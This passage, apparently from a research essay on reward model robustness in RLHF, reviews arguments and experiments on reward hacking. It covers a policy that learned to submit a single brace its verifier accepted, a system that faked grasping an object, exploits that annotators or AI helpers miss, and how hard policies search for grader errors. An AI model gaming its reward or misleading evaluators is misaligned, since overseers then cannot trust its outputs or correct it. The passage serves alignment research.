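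Turner expects the same problem with goals as simple as planting flowers or playing tic-tac-toe, so he blames the design rather than the complexity of human values. Building a better grader doesn't solve it, because an agent that searches enough plans will find one that the grader badly overrates. He also argues that judging plans is not easier than producing them when the proposer knows how the grader works and designs plans to mislead it, though it may be easier when the proposals are honest.

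Training an agent with a reward model does not necessarily produce a design of this kind. Turner says his argument concerns how a trained agent makes decisions, not the use of grades to train it, and he accepts that a grader could help train an agent that cares about the task itself. A chat assistant trained with RLHF writes its answers without consulting the reward model, so it may resemble the second child.

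Best-of-n sampling fits Turner's description better, because the deployed system itself picks answers by their scores. But choosing among 16 answers is a weak search. An agent that explores many possible futures and picks the one with the highest estimated value searches much harder, and Turner's argument applies fully to it.

Avoiding such agents doesn't make the reward model's errors harmless, though, because the training algorithm still reinforces high-scoring outputs. In the mathematics experiments of Huang and Zeng's team, the policy didn't have to try to fool its verifier to end up submitting a single brace. It only had to produce one occasionally, because the verifier accepted it and the algorithm then made it more probable.

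The design does affect which exploits an agent can find. Ordinary reinforcement learning can strengthen only responses the policy has produced, while an agent that reasons about its grader can work out an exploit before trying it. Training could also turn a policy into such an agent if thinking about the grader earns more reward than thinking about the task. Turner identifies this as an outcome to avoid, but developers would still need a way to tell which kind of agent they had trained.

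### Whether networks learn the intended concept

*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, by Zack Davis, discusses whether better training could make a reward model reliable enough to withstand a powerful search for its errors. It quotes a 2018 disagreement between the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected functions learned by gradient descent to keep "weird squiggles", odd errors that a powerful intelligence could find and that no realistic amount of computing power would remove. Christiano guessed that a network needs more capacity and data to classify all slightly altered pictures correctly than to classify most of them correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

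Davis tentatively thinks later experiments favour Christiano, because of how attacks on adversarially trained classifiers look. A successful attack on an ordinary digit classifier can look like faint noise. But attacks on the network that Mądry and colleagues trained had to make changes large enough to mean something to a person, such as erasing part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4. Gaziv and colleagues fooled both robust classifiers and people with changes of size at most 30, on a scale where two photographs typically differ by about 130. If an attack has to change how a picture looks to people, the network's boundary between two categories must be close to the one people draw.

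One commenter objected that adversarial training may teach a network to give less weight to particular features without changing whatever made it prefer them, so a new kind of attack would still work. The commenter's example was that image classifiers rely too much on texture and too little on shape. Another replied that scale reduces this bias, since a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters relies on shape 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people. The first commenter suspected that designers had worked on the bias directly, in which case scale alone would not explain the improvement.

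Work on the causes of adversarial examples partly supports the objection. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Ilyas and colleagues write that patching "bugs" will not by itself remove the vulnerability, because features that generalise well can also cause it. Nakkiran (2019) argues that some adversarial examples are just bugs, because those he constructed without useful features don't transfer to other networks. He also built an artificial dataset on which standard networks stayed robust as long as the labels contained no noise and the networks did not overfit. Preference labels do contain noise, because labellers often disagree.

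If adversarial training taught a network the intended concept, the network should also resist kinds of attack it wasn't trained on. By that test, the evidence from reward models so far favours the objection. Tamber and colleagues' most broadly trained reward model still failed against nearly every attack of a kind absent from its training. That model had only 3 billion parameters, so the result doesn't refute Christiano's guess about networks with enough capacity and data.

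Good answers may also be a harder category to learn than pictures of digits. Another commenter on the essay doubted that a category such as "profitable business plan" has a smooth boundary, since a tiny change to a plan can change the outcome completely. Similarly, changing one digit of a dose in medical advice can make a good answer dangerous, while rewording every sentence may change nothing that matters. A robust reward model would have to give the answer with the changed dose a very different score and the reworded answer about the same score, so training it to give similar texts similar scores could make it worse.

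### How the need for labels grows with capability

Several results support Greenblatt's expectation that sample efficiency will improve. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models withstood more optimisation. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, 1,000 fresh comparisons per round were enough to prevent a collapse in quality. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), also from FAR AI, reports that larger models become clearly more robust under adversarial training, while models fine-tuned only on clean data improve little with size. Scale therefore seems to help much more when developers keep correcting exploits than when they only train a bigger model.

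RLHF with fresh labels is a form of adversarial training, because the policy finds responses that exploit the reward model, which is then retrained on people's corrections. Gleave points out that networks have remained vulnerable even after deliberate adversarial training, as the patched versions of KataGo did, and he sees no reason why RLHF should do better by accident. These vulnerabilities matter less if the reward model only has to be accurate about the current policy's responses.

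His stronger point is that today's experience may not carry over to more capable systems. RLHF may need few labels now because it mostly brings out abilities the language model acquired in pretraining. Training a policy to do something much better than any person in its training data would take many more reinforcement learning steps, with more labels and more opportunities to exploit the reward model. One reply was that predicting human writing well may already require more ability than the writers had. If so, RLHF could reach superhuman performance without teaching new skills.

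None of these experiments measured how many labels a policy needs as it becomes more capable. Researchers could do so with a gold model in place of people, by training policies of several sizes on increasingly difficult tasks and counting the comparisons needed to keep the gold reward from falling. The result would matter beyond reward models, because *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argues that much past alignment work is necessary only if RLHF is prohibitively sample-inefficient.

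### Whether judges recognise the exploits

Greenblatt's argument explicitly assumes that people reject an exploit when they see it. People easily reject gibberish, but other exploits are less obvious. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked a 70-billion-parameter reward model, in 17% of cases annotators did not agree that the answer was worse. These cases may include exploits that the annotators missed, although some of the answers may have been good. Gleave also mentions training that taught a system to look as if it were grasping an object when it wasn't.

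The results of Gaziv and colleagues suggest that a search can also find inputs that people misjudge. If so, even a reward model that imitated its labellers perfectly would give high scores to answers that mislead them, and new labels would not fix this.

For tasks that people cannot judge alone, researchers propose scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate the work, for example by debating its flaws. Gleave thinks the sample-efficiency argument fails in this setting, because if an exploit fools the AI helpers and the work is too complex for a person to assess, nobody will correct the error.

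He sees one possible way out, which is to train a model to give the answer a person would give wherever a person can judge, and to say "I don't know" on everything else, including adversarial inputs. The oversight procedure would then work through the unknown cases. Recognising an adversarial input may be easier than judging it correctly, but it is still far from solved. For example, flagging unusual scores barely worked for Shihab and colleagues.

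### How hard the policy searches

Even if people recognise every exploit they see, they have to see each one before training has reinforced it too far. Suppose a policy produces a certain exploit once in a million responses, and each training step multiplies the odds of producing it by 1.1. The exploit makes up about 0.01% of responses after 50 steps, 1.4% after 100 and 99.5% after 200. Developers who label 1,000 responses every 50 steps will probably miss it at step 50 and find about 14 cases at step 100. If they label only every 200 steps, almost every response will contain the exploit by the time they first check.

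If a policy learned faster, so that the odds of it using the exploit doubled at every step, half of its responses would use the exploit within 20 steps, and labelling every 50 steps would be too slow. Developers could still go back to an earlier version of the policy, as Gleave proposes, but they would have wasted computation and would need to label more often. He doubts that people can label fast enough or in large enough numbers for very capable systems, and notes that developers already collect as little fresh human data as they can.

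Current evidence suggests that a deliberate attack searches for exploits much harder than ordinary training does. Adv-RM found exploits three to five times as often as policies overtrained against the same reward models, and a KL penalty strongly discourages gibberish, though not flattery. These results support Greenblatt's position for present systems. But ordinary training can also find an exploit that ruins a run, as it did with the policy that learned to submit a brace.

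Developers might also try to escape the problem by training without a reward model. Greenblatt suggested that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs directly, should remove the concern about robustness in standard RLHF. The method starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, and rearranges it to express the reward through the policy's own probabilities:

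$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+b(x).$$

The offset for each prompt, $b(x)$, cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss, so developers can minimise that loss by adjusting the policy alone.

Gleave suspected that this would hide reward hacking instead of eliminating it, because the policy now contains an implicit reward model fitted to the same pairs. Later measurements support him, since methods of this kind follow the same overoptimisation curve as reinforcement learning.
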